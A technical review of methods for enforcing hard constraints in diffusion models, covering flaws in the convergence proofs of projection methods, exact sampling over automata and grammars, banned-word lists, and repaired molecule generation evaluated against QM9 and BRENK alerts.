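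This argument needs a projection that works and a step size that shrinks to zero, but it doesn't use convexity or Theorems 1 and 2. Christopher and colleagues, who first presented these results in the paper on Projected Diffusion Models, note that the corollary does not hold for a variant of the sampler whose step size doesn't strictly decrease. That variant still produced good videos of a moving object.

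The corollary also applies to the sample just *before* a projection. The final output satisfies the constraints because of the last projection, and the theorems do not cover whether a solver can compute that projection.

### Bowls, hills and room to spare

The assumption that the log-density is convex is almost certainly a slip. The sampling loop climbs the log-density, so it needs a concave function, which curves downwards, rather than a convex one, which curves upwards. The log-density of a Gaussian, for example, is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant, which is concave. If it were $+x^2/2$, the density would grow without limit away from zero, so there would be no most likely sample $\Phi$ and the probabilities could not sum to one. The proof refers to reaching a "global minimum", so the assumption was probably meant for the negative log-density. The corresponding theorem in the earlier paper assumes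 that the *gradient* of the log-density is convex, but the gradient is a vector, and the ordinary definition of convexity applies only to functions whose values are single numbers.

Replacing "convex" with "concave" makes the assumption meaningful but very restrictive. A log-concave density can't have two separate peaks, because the midpoint between two equally likely samples must be at least as likely as they are. The assumption therefore excludes the robot example, where the two routes around an obstacle form separate peaks.

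Theorem 1 has another problem when the most likely sample is already feasible. Then $\rho$ is $\Phi$, and the inequality requires the update to land exactly on it. With the log-density $-x^2/2$ and a fixed step size of 0.1, each noise-free update multiplies the distance to the peak by 0.9, so the sample approaches the peak but never reaches it. The proof of Theorem 2 in the NSD paper also ends with the wrong comparison. It compares an updated sample with the projection of that updated sample, whose error is zero by definition, but the theorem is about projecting first and then updating. The appendix of the earlier paper uses the correct order.

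Convexity of the feasible set matters because a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point to any sample, called the projection, and a solver that keeps lowering its objective can't get trapped at a worse point. For convex sets, the NSD paper relies on a standard result that the augmented Lagrangian method converges to the projection if *Slater's condition* holds, meaning that at least one point satisfies the constraints with room to spare. For example, if the feasible set is the intersection of two discs, the condition holds when the discs overlap but fails when they touch at a single point.

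Without that room, the multiplier may have to grow without bound. Suppose the sample is 2 and the rule is $y^2 \le 0$, which only $y = 0$ satisfies. Minimising $(y-2)^2 + \lambda y^2$ gives $y = 2/(1+\lambda)$, so a multiplier of 99 gives 0.02 and no finite multiplier gives exactly zero. Rules that require an exact value often leave no room, although linear equations are exempt from the condition. Even when the condition holds, convergence is only reached in the limit of infinitely many rounds, and a real solver stops earlier.

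### A shrinking distance for tokens

CDD's Theorem 4.1 is more ambitious, because it covers some sets that are not convex. In plain words, the distance to the feasible set shrinks by some fraction at each step, apart from a small added error. Let $D_t$ be the KL distance to $C$ from the denoised but uncorrected sample at one step, and $D_s$ the same distance at the next step. The theorem of Cardei and colleagues then reads

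$$D_s \ \le\ (1-\alpha_t)\,D_t + (\alpha_{t+1}\,G)^2$$

Here $G$ is an upper bound on the length of the score, and $\alpha_t$ is proportional to the step size $\gamma_t$. The theorem assumes that $C$ is non-empty and $\beta$-prox-regular, and that $\gamma_t \le \beta/(2G^2)$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $G = 1$, a distance of 1 falls to at most 0.91, then 0.829, and the bound levels off at 0.1. For the bound to approach zero, $\alpha$ has to shrink over time, but not too quickly. If the values of $\alpha$ sum to 0.2, for example, the bound never falls below four-fifths of the starting distance.

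*Prox-regularity* is a weaker condition than convexity. Roughly, it means that every point close enough to the set has exactly one nearest member. For example, the free space on a floor with a round pillar is not convex, but every point inside the pillar except its centre has a single nearest free point. If the pillar is square, a point just inside a corner, on the diagonal, is equally close to two walls, however near it is to the corner. Prox-regularity therefore allows smooth dents in the feasible set but not sharp ones.

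The condition is also local. *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* (Christopher, Seamann and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, makes this explicit. Its correction problem has a best solution for any non-empty closed set, but that solution is guaranteed to be unique only if the predicted sample is already near the set. Theorem 4.1 does not require the sample to be near the set, even though the sampling loop starts from pure noise.

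The proof in CDD's appendix does not establish the theorem. It begins with diffusion "in the image space" and never returns to tokens. It also writes the distance as a KL divergence but uses the gradient of the squared Euclidean distance, $2(x - \mathcal{P}_C(x))$. The difference is small for the vector 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 with the first token forbidden, where shifting a little probability from the first token to the second reduces the squared distance at a rate of 0.6 and the KL divergence at a rate of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For 0.98, 0.01, 0.01, the rates are 1.94 and 4.6. As the second token's probability approaches zero, the KL rate grows without limit, while the Euclidean rate never exceeds 2. The proof requires a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, but the KL divergence doesn't have one when a single token holds nearly all the probability, as is often the case in a language model's vectors.

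No later step in the appendix closes this gap. The proof would need a small Euclidean distance to imply a small KL divergence. The reverse is true, but this implication fails when some probabilities are close to zero. Setting a minimum probability for every token would fix this, but since the probabilities sum to one, the standard bound would then include a factor at least as large as the vocabulary size, for example 50,000.

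Two other steps fail even if one reads every distance as Euclidean:

- The final inequality bounds the distance of the *earlier* sample by that of the *later* one. The theorem needs the opposite.
- The shrinking factor appears only because a term goes missing. The proof splits the distance $d$ into $(1-2\beta\gamma)d$ and $2\beta\gamma d$, then drops the second part. Keeping it leaves $d$ plus an error, with no shrinkage. The proof also replaces a constant in the error term, $8\beta + 2 + 16/\beta$, with 1, although it is above 24 for every positive $\beta$.

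A simpler and stronger argument, the same one that supports NSD's Corollary 3, works for continuous data and doesn't require prox-regularity. If the last projection succeeded, the sample was in $C$, so a noise-free update of length at most $\gamma G$ leaves it within $\gamma G$ of $C$. The squared distance is then at most $\gamma^2 G^2$, whatever it was before. The argument doesn't carry over to masked text models, because their updates are not small. When such a model fills in a blank, the vector at that position jumps from full weight on the blank to full weight on a word, a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2}$ no matter how many steps the loop has.

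### Constraints that are not convex

Few of the constraints in these experiments are convex. The NSD paper describes collision avoidance as highly non-convex. Toxicity thresholds apply to decoded text, and banning even one word from that text makes the set of allowed probability vectors non-convex. The rule that a molecule must be absent from a database imposes many such bans, one for each molecule in the database.

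Christopher and colleagues call one of their constraints convex when it isn't. In the task with material images, exactly $K$ pixels must be dark (below zero on a scale from −1 to 1). For a two-pixel image with $K = 1$, (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both pass, but their average, (0, 0), has no dark pixel and fails.

The guarantee still holds because a program can compute the nearest passing image directly. Turning a light pixel of value 0.2 dark adds about $0.2^2$ to the squared distance from the original image, and turning a dark pixel of value −0.1 light adds $0.1^2$. Choosing a lighter pixel to be dark over a darker one never reduces this distance, so the $K$ darkest pixels should be the dark ones. For the pixels −0.6, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 with $K=1$, the program raises −0.1 to 0, which adds 0.01. Raising −0.6 instead would add 0.36. A pixel that has to become dark must go slightly below zero, since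 zero counts as light.

The earlier paper also lists its human-motion task among the convex cases. That task requires the lowest point of a figure to be exactly at floor height. A figure with its left foot at height 0 and its right foot at height 1 passes, and so does its mirror image. Their average has both feet at 0.5 and fails, so the constraint set is not convex. Again, a violation can be repaired directly, by moving the whole figure up or down.

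For the database rule, Cardei and colleagues search through alternative sequences in order of cost until they find one that isn't in the database. If the database has $N$ entries, a search that never repeats a candidate succeeds within $N+1$ candidates. This guarantees that the string is new, but not that it is chemically valid.

Collision avoidance and toxicity have no such shortcut, so an iterative solver has to find a passing sample, and the theorems don't show that it will. In one task in the protein paper, a protein had to fit inside a box while leaving a cone-shaped space empty. The allowed region is not convex, but it is built from simple convex shapes, so the projection has a formula. With projection after every step, all samples met the rule, but none was a realistic protein, because atoms piled up along the edges of the box and the cone. When Christopher and colleagues also enforced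 bond lengths and angles, the projection did not converge for any sample at any step.

Their own method corrects the predicted clean structure instead of the noisy one, then adds noise back. Every sample met the constraints, and 97.8% of the structures were realistic. The theorem bounds the distance remaining after a correction. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the constraint and $\eta$ is the assumed variance of the denoiser's error, at most $1/\sqrt{2\lambda\eta}$ of the original distance remains, or about 7% when $\lambda\eta = 100$. An exact calculation gives $1/(1+\lambda\eta)$, or about 1%. Under both formulas, the distance reaches zero only in the limit of infinite weight. The result also assumes that the solver finds the best solution.

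### A guarantee from the stopping rule

The NSD appendix proposes using the true test to end the loop. The program keeps changing a sample $y$ while it fails the test ($\phi(y) = 0$) and returns it only when it passes ($\phi(y) = 1$). Every returned sample therefore passes the test. This guarantee is much simpler and needs no assumption about the shape of the feasible set.

Computer scientists call this *partial correctness*, meaning that the program's answer is right if it finishes, but it isn't guaranteed to finish. The guarantee also requires that nothing changes the sample after the test. Another denoising step, a random draw of tokens from the final vectors, or rounding when saving a file could make the sample violate the constraint. Even then, the guarantee is only that the sample passes the test. Zampini and colleagues therefore describe their guarantee for learned constraints as holding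 "within the confidence levels of the classifier".

The cap on iterations can stop the procedure before the sample passes the test. The NSD paper describes the procedure as "returning a feasible" sample in either case, but the proof covers only samples that pass. During the loop this does little harm, since a later correction may still succeed. At the end, the program has to test the sample once more and must not release it if it fails. The program can instead report failure, start again from new noise, or return a stored output that has already passed.

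Restarting helps if failures are mostly random. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, three attempts will all fail only once in a thousand cases. Restarting is useless if the solver never converges, as with the protein constraints, so the number of restarts needs a limit too. Only a refusal or a stored output is certain to end the process without releasing a failing sample.

Generating samples normally and discarding the failures gives the same guarantee. A correction method can improve on this only by releasing a sample more often or by producing better samples. A violation rate of zero among released outputs is therefore hard to interpret without the share of attempts that the program withheld.

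### Casper: a proof that the procedure ends

For a narrower class of constraints, one can prove that the procedure ends and that its output satisfies them. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a layer that corrects a neural network's probability vectors. The layer handles constraints in propositional logic over variables with finitely many values, such as "if the shape is big, it is a circle".

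With one variable, the layer leaves the probability vector unchanged if its most likely value is allowed. Otherwise it picks the most likely allowed value and raises its probability just above the rest. If the network gives three colours the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first is allowed, the layer returns 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2, using a margin of 0.01. The margin avoids the ties that CDD's projection tends to produce. When several values are allowed, the feasible set is a nonconvex union of convex pieces, one for each allowed value, so the layer can compare the pieces directly.

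With many variables, an early choice can leave no valid option for a later one. Suppose big shapes must be circles and red shapes must not be. Choosing "red" and then "big" leaves no allowed shape. Before the layer runs, a compilation step works backwards through the variables and adds the rules needed to prevent this, in this case "red shapes are small". It also detects constraints that contradict each other. If there are none, the layer fixes the variables one at a time and always finds an allowed value. Konathala and colleagues prove that, for any satisfiable set of constraints, the output satisfies them all, regardless of the network, the input or the order of variables.

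However, compilation requires computation that in the worst case grows in proportion to $k^{w+1}$. Here $k$ is the largest number of values a variable can take, and $w$, the *conflict width*, is the largest number of earlier variables to which compilation links a single variable. With 10 values and a width of 3, this factor is 10,000. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 1, it is 2.5 billion. Some constraints on text have more compact forms, such as automata.

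The layer never revisits a choice, so its output also may not be the nearest valid one overall. Suppose the network gives the first variable a probability of 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, but A forces the second variable to take a value with probability 0.01, while B allows one with probability 0.99. The layer still chooses A, although the network's probabilities make the combination with B about 95 times as likely.

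In one experiment, a network had to find the lowest-weight path across a 30 by 30 map from an image of the terrain. It produced a valid path in 6.4% of cases without the layer and in all cases with it, once any loops were removed. Only 12.1% of the paths had the lowest possible weight. For Sudoku, the researchers applied the layer to each row, column and box separately, so the theorem covers each of these 27 groups but not the whole board.

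Konathala and colleagues did not test the layer on a diffusion model. A discrete denoiser produces the same kind of probability vectors, so the layer could in principle replace the projection there. Someone would first have to write the requirement as logical rules, which is feasible for a ban on certain words but not for a toxicity classifier or a physics simulator.

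## Exact sampling for constraints written as automata or grammars

Some rules about text are simple enough to write as a *finite automaton* or a *context-free grammar*, the two standard ways to describe a format exactly. A program can then draw from the legal strings directly instead of moving a failing sample towards them, so it needs no penalty, surrogate or convergence theorem.

### Two ways to describe a format

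A finite automaton reads a string from left to right and has a fixed number of states. Its current state and the next character determine which state it moves to, and the string is legal if reading ends in an accepting state. An automaton for times on a 24-hour clock, such as 17:45, needs seven states, plus one for strings that have already failed. Any digit may follow a first digit of 0 or 1, but only 0 to 3 may follow a 2, so these two cases need separate states. Regular expressions, which programmers use to search text, describe the same class of formats as finite automata.

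Formulas with brackets, as in a spreadsheet, need a context-free grammar. One possible rule is that an expression is either a number or two expressions joined by a plus sign and enclosed in brackets. Because the rule refers to itself, brackets can nest to any depth. A finite automaton can't check this, since a fixed number of states can't count an unlimited number of open brackets. Capping the depth makes a finite automaton possible, but the number of states grows quickly with the cap. Two types of bracket nested up to ten deep require 2,048 states, according to a formula in *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

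### Why masking illegal tokens fails

A left-to-right model can easily follow an automaton. Before each token, the program sets the probability of every illegal continuation to zero and rescales the rest. In a 24-hour time, for example, it allows only 0 to 3 after a first digit of 2.

A diffusion model may fill both digits of the hour in the same step. Suppose 17 and 23 are equally likely. Because the model draws the two digits independently, it produces 13, 17, 23 and 27 equally often. A filter that checks each position separately can't prevent 27, because 2 is a legal first digit and 7 is a legal second digit.

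One could instead work through the draft from left to right and mask as usual. Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, tested this on a task that requires output in JSON, a common data format. Without any constraint, 85% of Dream-7B-Instruct's outputs matched the required structure, but only 30% did with masking. Masking guarantees only that the text so far could still become legal, so an output can reach its length limit with brackets still open.

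### Drawing a legal draft

The method of Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, takes the whole draft into account. At each denoising step, it samples from the denoiser's independent probabilities $p_i$, restricted to the set $C$ of legal strings:

$$p(x \mid x_t, C) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbf{1}[x \in C]\prod_{i} p_i(x_i)$$

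Here $Z$ is the total probability of all legal strings. Listing them is impossible for realistic lengths, but many partial strings lead to the same state of the automaton, and from there on they have the same legal continuations. The program can therefore work with states instead of strings. Let $\beta_i(s)$ be the probability that independently drawn tokens after position $i$ complete a legal string, starting from state $s$. At the end of the string, this is 1 for accepting states and 0 for all others. The program then works backwards:

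$$\beta_{i-1}(s) = \sum_v p_i(v)\,\beta_i\big(\delta(s,v)\big)$$

where $\delta(s,v)$ is the state that follows $s$ after token $v$. This is *dynamic programming*: the program solves each subproblem once and reuses the answer.

As an example, take strings of three letters, each "a" or "b", that must contain exactly one "b". The denoiser gives "b" a probability of 0.5 in the first position, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The automaton needs two live states, "no b yet" and "one b".

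| Letters still to come | Chance of a legal ending from "no b yet" | Chance of a legal ending from "one b" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.44 | 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.46 | not needed |

The last row gives $Z = 0.46$, so an unconstrained draft would be illegal 54% of the time. The program draws letters from left to right and weights each choice by the chance that the rest of the draft will be legal. The first letter is "b" with probability 0.5 × 0.48 / 0.46, or about 0.52, and both remaining letters must be "a". If the first letter is "a", the second is "b" with probability 0.2 × 0.60 / 0.44, or about 0.27.

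Listing the strings confirms the result. The legal strings "baa", "aba" and "aab" have weights of 0.24, 0.06 and 0.16. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives restricted probabilities of about 0.52, 0.13 and 0.35. Ordinary left-to-right masking would give 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 instead, because it ignores how likely each choice is to lead to a legal ending.

The sampling loop keeps some tokens of the draft, turns the others back into blanks and calls the denoiser again. Since the kept tokens come from a legal draft, at least one legal completion always remains. At the last step the loop keeps the whole draft, so the output is legal. This fails only if no string of the available length satisfies the constraint, which the program detects because $Z$ is then zero. Unlike the projections in Constrained Discrete Diffusion, the method gives illegal strings a probability of exactly zero, so the guarantee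 also holds when the loop draws tokens at random.

The constraint also changes which tokens the loop should keep. Dang and Ermon rank them by their probability among legal drafts instead of their original probability. In the example, this raises the probability of an "a" in the middle from 0.80 to 0.87. On one test of writing function calls in Python format, LLaDA-8B's accuracy was 60.1% without the constraint, 58.7% with legal drafts but the original ranking, and 71.4% with the new ranking.

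### Legal outputs and correct answers

Dang and Ermon tested Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B on six datasets. In two, xLAM and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the model turns a request into a call to a software function. The others cover small Sudoku puzzles, the arithmetic game Countdown, database queries (Spider) and school mathematics (GSM-Symbolic). The only baseline was the same model without the constraint. The table shows Dream-7B's accuracy in per cent, first with the most likely tokens and then with randomly drawn ones.

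| Task | Most likely, free | Most likely, constrained | Random, free | Random, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL live, JSON | 63.9 | 71.5 | 22.3 | 69.0 |
| BFCL live, Python | 22.4 | 69.7 | 2.8 | 67.8 |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 36.4 | 92.4 | 4.7 | 91.9 |
| Countdown | 53.6 | 100 | 35.2 | 100 |
| Spider | 52.7 | 53.0 | 15.5 | 52.1 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 39.9 | 40.2 | 15.0 | 38.0 |

All constrained outputs were legal, but how much this helped depended on what the automaton covered. The Countdown automaton checks the arithmetic and the target number, so a legal output is a correct answer. The Sudoku automaton fixes only the layout and the given digits. This still helped a lot, because the unconstrained model often overwrote the given digits. For Spider, 27.8% of the unconstrained outputs in the first column broke the rules, but making every output legal raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points,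 because a query can follow the grammar of the database language and still retrieve the wrong data.

Some function calls were wrong in the same way. One request was to set an air conditioner to cool mode and did not mention the fan. The constrained model set the fan to "HIGH", one of the three permitted values, while the reference answer had "MID".

The running time depends on how the program organises the calculation. Working through positions one after another raised the time per output from 24.3 to 51.9 seconds on 200 BFCL examples. Dang and Ermon's faster version first draws the state in the middle of the string, then repeats this within each half in parallel. For 256 tokens, this replaces 256 consecutive steps with about eight levels. It does more arithmetic but suits graphics processors, and the time per output rose only 4%, to 25.4 seconds. Accuracy on these examples rose from 67.5%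 to 79.2%.

### The most likely legal string

Suresh and colleagues had already applied dynamic programming to regular expressions in 2025. Their method, DINGO, has the same structure as Dang and Ermon's but takes a maximum instead of a sum, so it finds the most probable legal string. In the three-letter example, that is always "baa". Suresh and colleagues call this "distribution-preserving", but it doesn't sample from the constrained distribution, which would produce "baa" only 52% of the time. Dang and Ermon's method can either find the most probable string or sample from the constrained distribution.

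DINGO's theorem guarantees that the output is the beginning of a legal string, but not that it is complete. In the JSON test, all outputs were complete and matched the required structure. The average time for Dream-7B-Instruct rose from 6.40 to 6.55 seconds. On GSM-Symbolic, the same model's well-formed answers rose from 61% to 100%, and its correct answers from 32% to 36%.

### Checking proposals against a grammar

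*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) describes a method for programming languages that checks one proposed token at a time. The method builds a simple automaton that accepts every way of filling the gaps in the unfinished text, then combines it with the grammar and tests whether any string satisfies both. If none does, the method rejects the token and gets another from the model. This keeps illegal tokens out but, unlike dynamic programming, doesn't draw a joint sample from the legal drafts.

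The search can also get stuck. The program stops searching after 100 rejected proposals or at the length limit of 256 tokens, and then fills the gaps with a legal completion taken from the grammar instead of the model. For C++ functions written by LLaDA-8B, the share with correct syntax was 13.3% without constraints, 36.1% with checking alone and 99.7% with the fallback. The share that passed the functional tests was only 3.8%, 5.0% and 5.3%, so nearly all of the fallback's completions were valid C++ that didn't do what the task required. Across tasks and models, the median increase in running time was 30%.

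*Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in the check, which assumes that any number of tokens can fit between two fixed pieces of text to keep the calculation manageable. Suppose the draft contains `for (`, one blank and `)`. A C++ loop of this form needs at least two semicolons between the brackets, which normally take two tokens. The check accepts the closing bracket anyway, and the model then cannot complete the line.

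Their alternative fills the blanks before the last fixed token with up to ten samples from the model's own predictions. It accepts a proposed token if a parser can extend at least one of the results to a legal program. With Dream-7B, 96.0% of C++ outputs had correct syntax, compared with 87.6% for the older method and 76.2% without constraints. The comparison appears to leave out the older method's fallback, since one of that method's example outputs ends with an unfilled blank. The new check accounts for the number of blanks between fixed tokens but not the overall length limit, so a long program can still run out of space. It can also reject a good token if all ten samples fail. In a trial with unfinished programs that had a legal completion, it accepted 98.1% for Dream-7B and 97.3% for LLaDA-8B.

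### When the automaton gets too large

Many ordinary requirements are easy to state but need very large automata. JSON lets the fields of a record appear in any order, so the automaton has to distinguish every set of fields the model may already have written. Cao and colleagues prove that an automaton for $k$ required fields needs at least $2^k$ states, which is more than a million for 20 fields. A context-free grammar also grows exponentially with $k$. Earlier exact methods therefore prescribed a fixed order, which ruled out many valid outputs.

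Cao and colleagues store the set of fields already written as a variable and compute only the states the current draft can reach. Their program handled all of the BFCL formats with free field order, while an optimised finite-automaton method handled between 71% and 86%. DiffusionGemma's accuracy on BFCL was 37.3% under a fixed field order and 81.6% under a free one. An exact sampler can therefore lower accuracy considerably if its constraint is narrower than the actual requirement.

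References between distant parts of a text cause similar growth. If a model gives ten multiple-choice answers with four options each and then has to repeat them in order, an automaton needs $4^{10}$ states, about a million. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, link each answer directly to its copy, which takes ten tables of 16 entries. They can combine such links with an automaton for the format, for example to ensure that a JSON record refers only to entries that exist. Their program does not start if the tables would become too large, which happened for 110 of 1,483 chessboard puzzles. All the outputs it produced were legal.

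### Exact at each step, but not overall

Dang and Ermon's theorem concerns a single denoising step. The independent probabilities in that step are only the model's current estimate, and they change once the loop has fixed some tokens. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sequence of steps that are each exact generally doesn't reproduce the constrained distribution.

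In their example, a three-letter string must consist of any number of "a"s followed by at least one "b". The last letter is already "b", and the model fills the second position before the first. It initially gives "a" and "b" equal probability in each of these two positions. If the second letter is "a", the first must also be "a", which has probability 0.5. If the second is "b", the first can be either letter, so the probability of a legal choice is 1. The exact sampler therefore chooses "a" for the second position with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third.

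Once that "a" is in place, however, the denoiser raises the probability of an "a" in front of it from 0.5 to 0.9. The unconstrained model would produce "aab" 45% of the time and some other legal string 50% of the time. Discarding its illegal outputs would leave "aab" with a share of 45/95, or about 47%. The exact sampler produces it only 33% of the time, because it chose using the outdated 0.5. Filling all positions in a single step removes this error, but the model then predicts each token independently of the others.

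Thimmaiah and colleagues correct the error by running several drafts side by side. After each step, they weight each draft by the new probability of a legal ending divided by the old estimate (here 0.9/0.5), then resample the drafts in proportion to their weights. The resulting distribution approaches the constrained distribution as the number of drafts grows, but each draft needs its own calls to the denoiser.

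### Banned words

Exact sampling also requires someone to write the requirement as a manageable set of rules. In principle, an automaton could list all acceptable texts of up to 256 tokens, but someone would first have to decide which texts are acceptable. Suresh and colleagues note that their formats cannot express toxicity, and Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*, make the same point about the behaviour and security of programs. Correction by optimisation is still an option for such requirements, but it lacks the guarantee of exact sampling.

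A list of banned words, by contrast, is easy to write as an automaton. To ban "idiot", the state records how many of the word's opening letters the latest characters match, from zero to four, and a fifth matching letter makes the string illegal. If a "d" follows "idi", the state goes back to two instead of zero, because the last two letters, "id", could start the word. A list needs no more live states than it has letters, so 1,000 six-letter words need at most 6,000. Dang and Ermon's automata for Spider are typically larger than that.

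The automaton reads characters, so it also catches a banned word that the model splits into two tokens, such as "id" and "iot". In the method Suresh and colleagues describe, a program runs the characters of every token through the automaton from every state before generation starts, and records the state where each run ends.

The sampler can then guarantee that no banned word appears, but not that the text contains no insults. "Id1ot", "i d i o t" and "you have the brains of a brick" all pass. The ban can also make other insults more likely. Suppose the next word is "idiot" with probability 0.6, "imbecile" with 0.3 and "angel" with 0.1, and only "idiot" is on the list. If the rest of the text doesn't affect the choice, exact sampling raises "imbecile" to 0.75 and "angel" to 0.25. The chance of an insult falls only from 90% to 75%, even though the violation rate measured against the list is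 zero.

The same list also blocks harmless text. It rejects "Never call a colleague an idiot", and a ban on the letters "hell" rules out "hello" and "shell". Banning "hell" only as a separate word allows "hello" and "shell", but it also allows "hellish".

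## Experiments with properties that can be checked and repaired directly

For some requirements, such as a target number of dark pixels, a short program can both detect and repair a failure without an automaton or a gradient. Christopher and colleagues tested Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion (NSD) on requirements of this kind for molecules and images, and Cardei and colleagues tested Constrained Discrete Diffusion (CDD) on them for molecules and short texts. Violations fell to zero or nearly zero in every case. This is expected when the repair works by design, so what each test measures and how good the repaired outputs are matter more.

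### Molecules written as strings

A SMILES string describes a molecule in text. Letters stand for atoms, `=` for a double bond and `#` for a triple bond, and a pair of matching digits marks two atoms that join to close a ring. Hydrogen is usually omitted. Ethanol is `CCO`, acetaldehyde is `CC=O`, and ethylene oxide, a ring of two carbons and an oxygen, is `C1CO1`. The vocabulary in these experiments has forty symbols, and many sequences of them don't describe molecules. `C1CO` opens a ring without closing it, and `C=O=C` gives oxygen four bonds instead of two. A string counts as valid if the chemistry toolkit RDKit can parse it.

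Both methods use a uniform diffusion model trained on QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules, each with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms.

### Repairing flagged fragments

RDKit identifies which BRENK alerts for undesirable fragments a molecule triggers, but it provides no gradient. Christopher and colleagues wrote a repair for each of the five most frequent alerts instead of training a surrogate.

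| Alert | First repair | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aldehyde (C=O with a hydrogen on the carbon) | Turn it into an alcohol or a methyl ketone | Force a single bond to the oxygen, or remove the oxygen |
| Three-membered ring with an atom other than carbon | Insert a carbon to enlarge the ring | Break one bond of the ring, then all of them |
| Imine (C=N) | Make the bond single and add a hydrogen | Break the bond |
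| Triple bond | Replace `#` with `=` or a single bond | – |
| Isolated double bond between carbons | Replace `=` with a single bond | – |

Under these rules, acetaldehyde becomes ethanol or acetone, and ethylene oxide becomes a four-membered ring, `C1CCO1`. One repair can trigger another alert. For example, replacing `#` with `=` in `CC#C` gives `CC=C`, which has an isolated double bond, so the program has to combine the repairs and test the result against all five alerts.

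These edits are small, but they are projections only in a loose sense, because the program tries them in a fixed order and doesn't calculate which acceptable molecule is nearest to the original.

The next table gives the number of molecules that were new and passed all five alerts, followed by the percentage that failed each test.

| Model | New and passing | Not new | Aldehyde | Small ring | Imine | Triple bond | Isolated double bond |
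|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 5.3 | 99.0 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 21.2 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| Masked diffusion | 108.0 | 53.9 | 9.5 | 22.2 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Uniform diffusion | 132.3 | 70.8 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| NSD, alert repairs only | 392.0 | 51.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NSD, repairs and novelty search | 474.3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the alert repairs, which raise the count from 132 to 392. The search for new molecules adds another 82. The repairs also reduce the share of molecules that are not new, probably because an edited molecule is less likely to be one the model learned in training.

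The comparison lacks a uniform diffusion model whose molecules receive the same repairs after sampling. Those molecules would presumably pass the five alerts too, since the repairs work on any valid string. The table therefore shows that the repairs work, but not that they have to be made during sampling.

### Searching for a new molecule

Christopher and colleagues call a molecule novel if it is valid, differs from the others in the batch and is absent from QM9. If the current string is already in QM9, the program runs a *best-first search*, which tries alternative strings in order of their total penalty, lowest first. The penalty for replacing the most likely token at a position is the difference between its probability and that of the replacement, and the program adds up these penalties over the string.

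Suppose a string has two positions. The model gives C, N and O probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 in the second. The most likely string is `CO`, which is methanol. If that is in the database, the program tries alternatives in order of how much they reduce the token probabilities: `CN` (0.1), `CC` (0.4), then `NO` (0.5). Once it finds an unseen string, it makes those tokens the most likely ones and adds the string to the database, so that later samples can't repeat it.

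Cardei and colleagues describe this search as mathematically equivalent to a projection. That is true for their cost function, but not for the KL divergence that CDD uses elsewhere. In the example, the KL divergence is about 0.147 for `NO` and about 0.155 for `CC`, so a KL projection would choose `NO` first. The model also assigns `NO` a higher probability, 0.10 compared with 0.07 for `CC`.

In a separate test with only the novelty rule, CDD produced 511 valid and novel molecules, compared with 345 for the uniform model without the search. The violation rate, which counts only valid molecules, fell from 61.45% to zero. All of CDD's valid molecules were therefore novel, compared with 345 of the uniform model's 895. The search increased the number of novel molecules by 48% but reduced the number of valid ones by 43%. One baseline produced 1,023 valid molecules, so if every model made the same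 number of attempts, at least half of CDD's strings were not valid molecules. This is probably because the search stops at the first unseen string, whether or not it makes chemical sense.

NSD's results fit the same pattern. If its percentages also count only valid molecules, the version with only alert repairs produced about 803 valid molecules, and the version with the novelty search produced about 481.

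CDD's search also worked when combined with guidance towards drug-likeness, measured by a standard score called QED. The combination produced 161% or 203% more novel molecules than the best baseline, depending on the type of guidance, and the average QED stayed near 0.6.

There are two plausible reasons why 1.4% of NSD's molecules were still not novel. Several SMILES strings can describe the same molecule (`CCO` and `OCC` are both ethanol), so a new string can describe a known molecule. An alert repair that runs after the search can also turn a new molecule back into a known one. The second reason fits the results better, because CDD, which ran the search without alert repairs, had no violations.

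Novelty in this sense is a modest achievement. Aspirin would count as novel because it is too large for QM9. For molecules of up to nine atoms, absence from QM9 can even be a bad sign. QM9 is a subset of a computer enumeration of small molecules that follow simple rules of chemical stability, so a missing molecule may break one of those rules.

### What "non-toxic" means here

In *Lessons Learnt from Assembling Screening Libraries for Drug Discovery for Neglected Diseases*, Brenk, Schipani and colleagues (2007) at the University of Dundee compiled the alerts used in the BRENK filters to decide which commercially available compounds to buy for laboratory screening. They wanted to avoid compounds with features that chemists would later have to remove. The NSD paper states that the filters "ensure the sampled molecules are safe", which was not their original purpose.

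Some alerts mark groups that may be harmful, such as nitro groups, which may cause mutations. Others mark groups that react too easily, that the body is likely to handle poorly, or that interfere with laboratory tests. Brenk and colleagues checked the purity, identity and solubility of the compounds they bought, but not how well the alerts predict toxicity.

The alerts removed about 47% of 1.75 million distinct compounds. The researchers then inspected examples by eye and rejected some with potentially toxic or reactive groups that no rule covered. They also required each compound to have between 10 and 27 non-hydrogen atoms, which would exclude every molecule in QM9.

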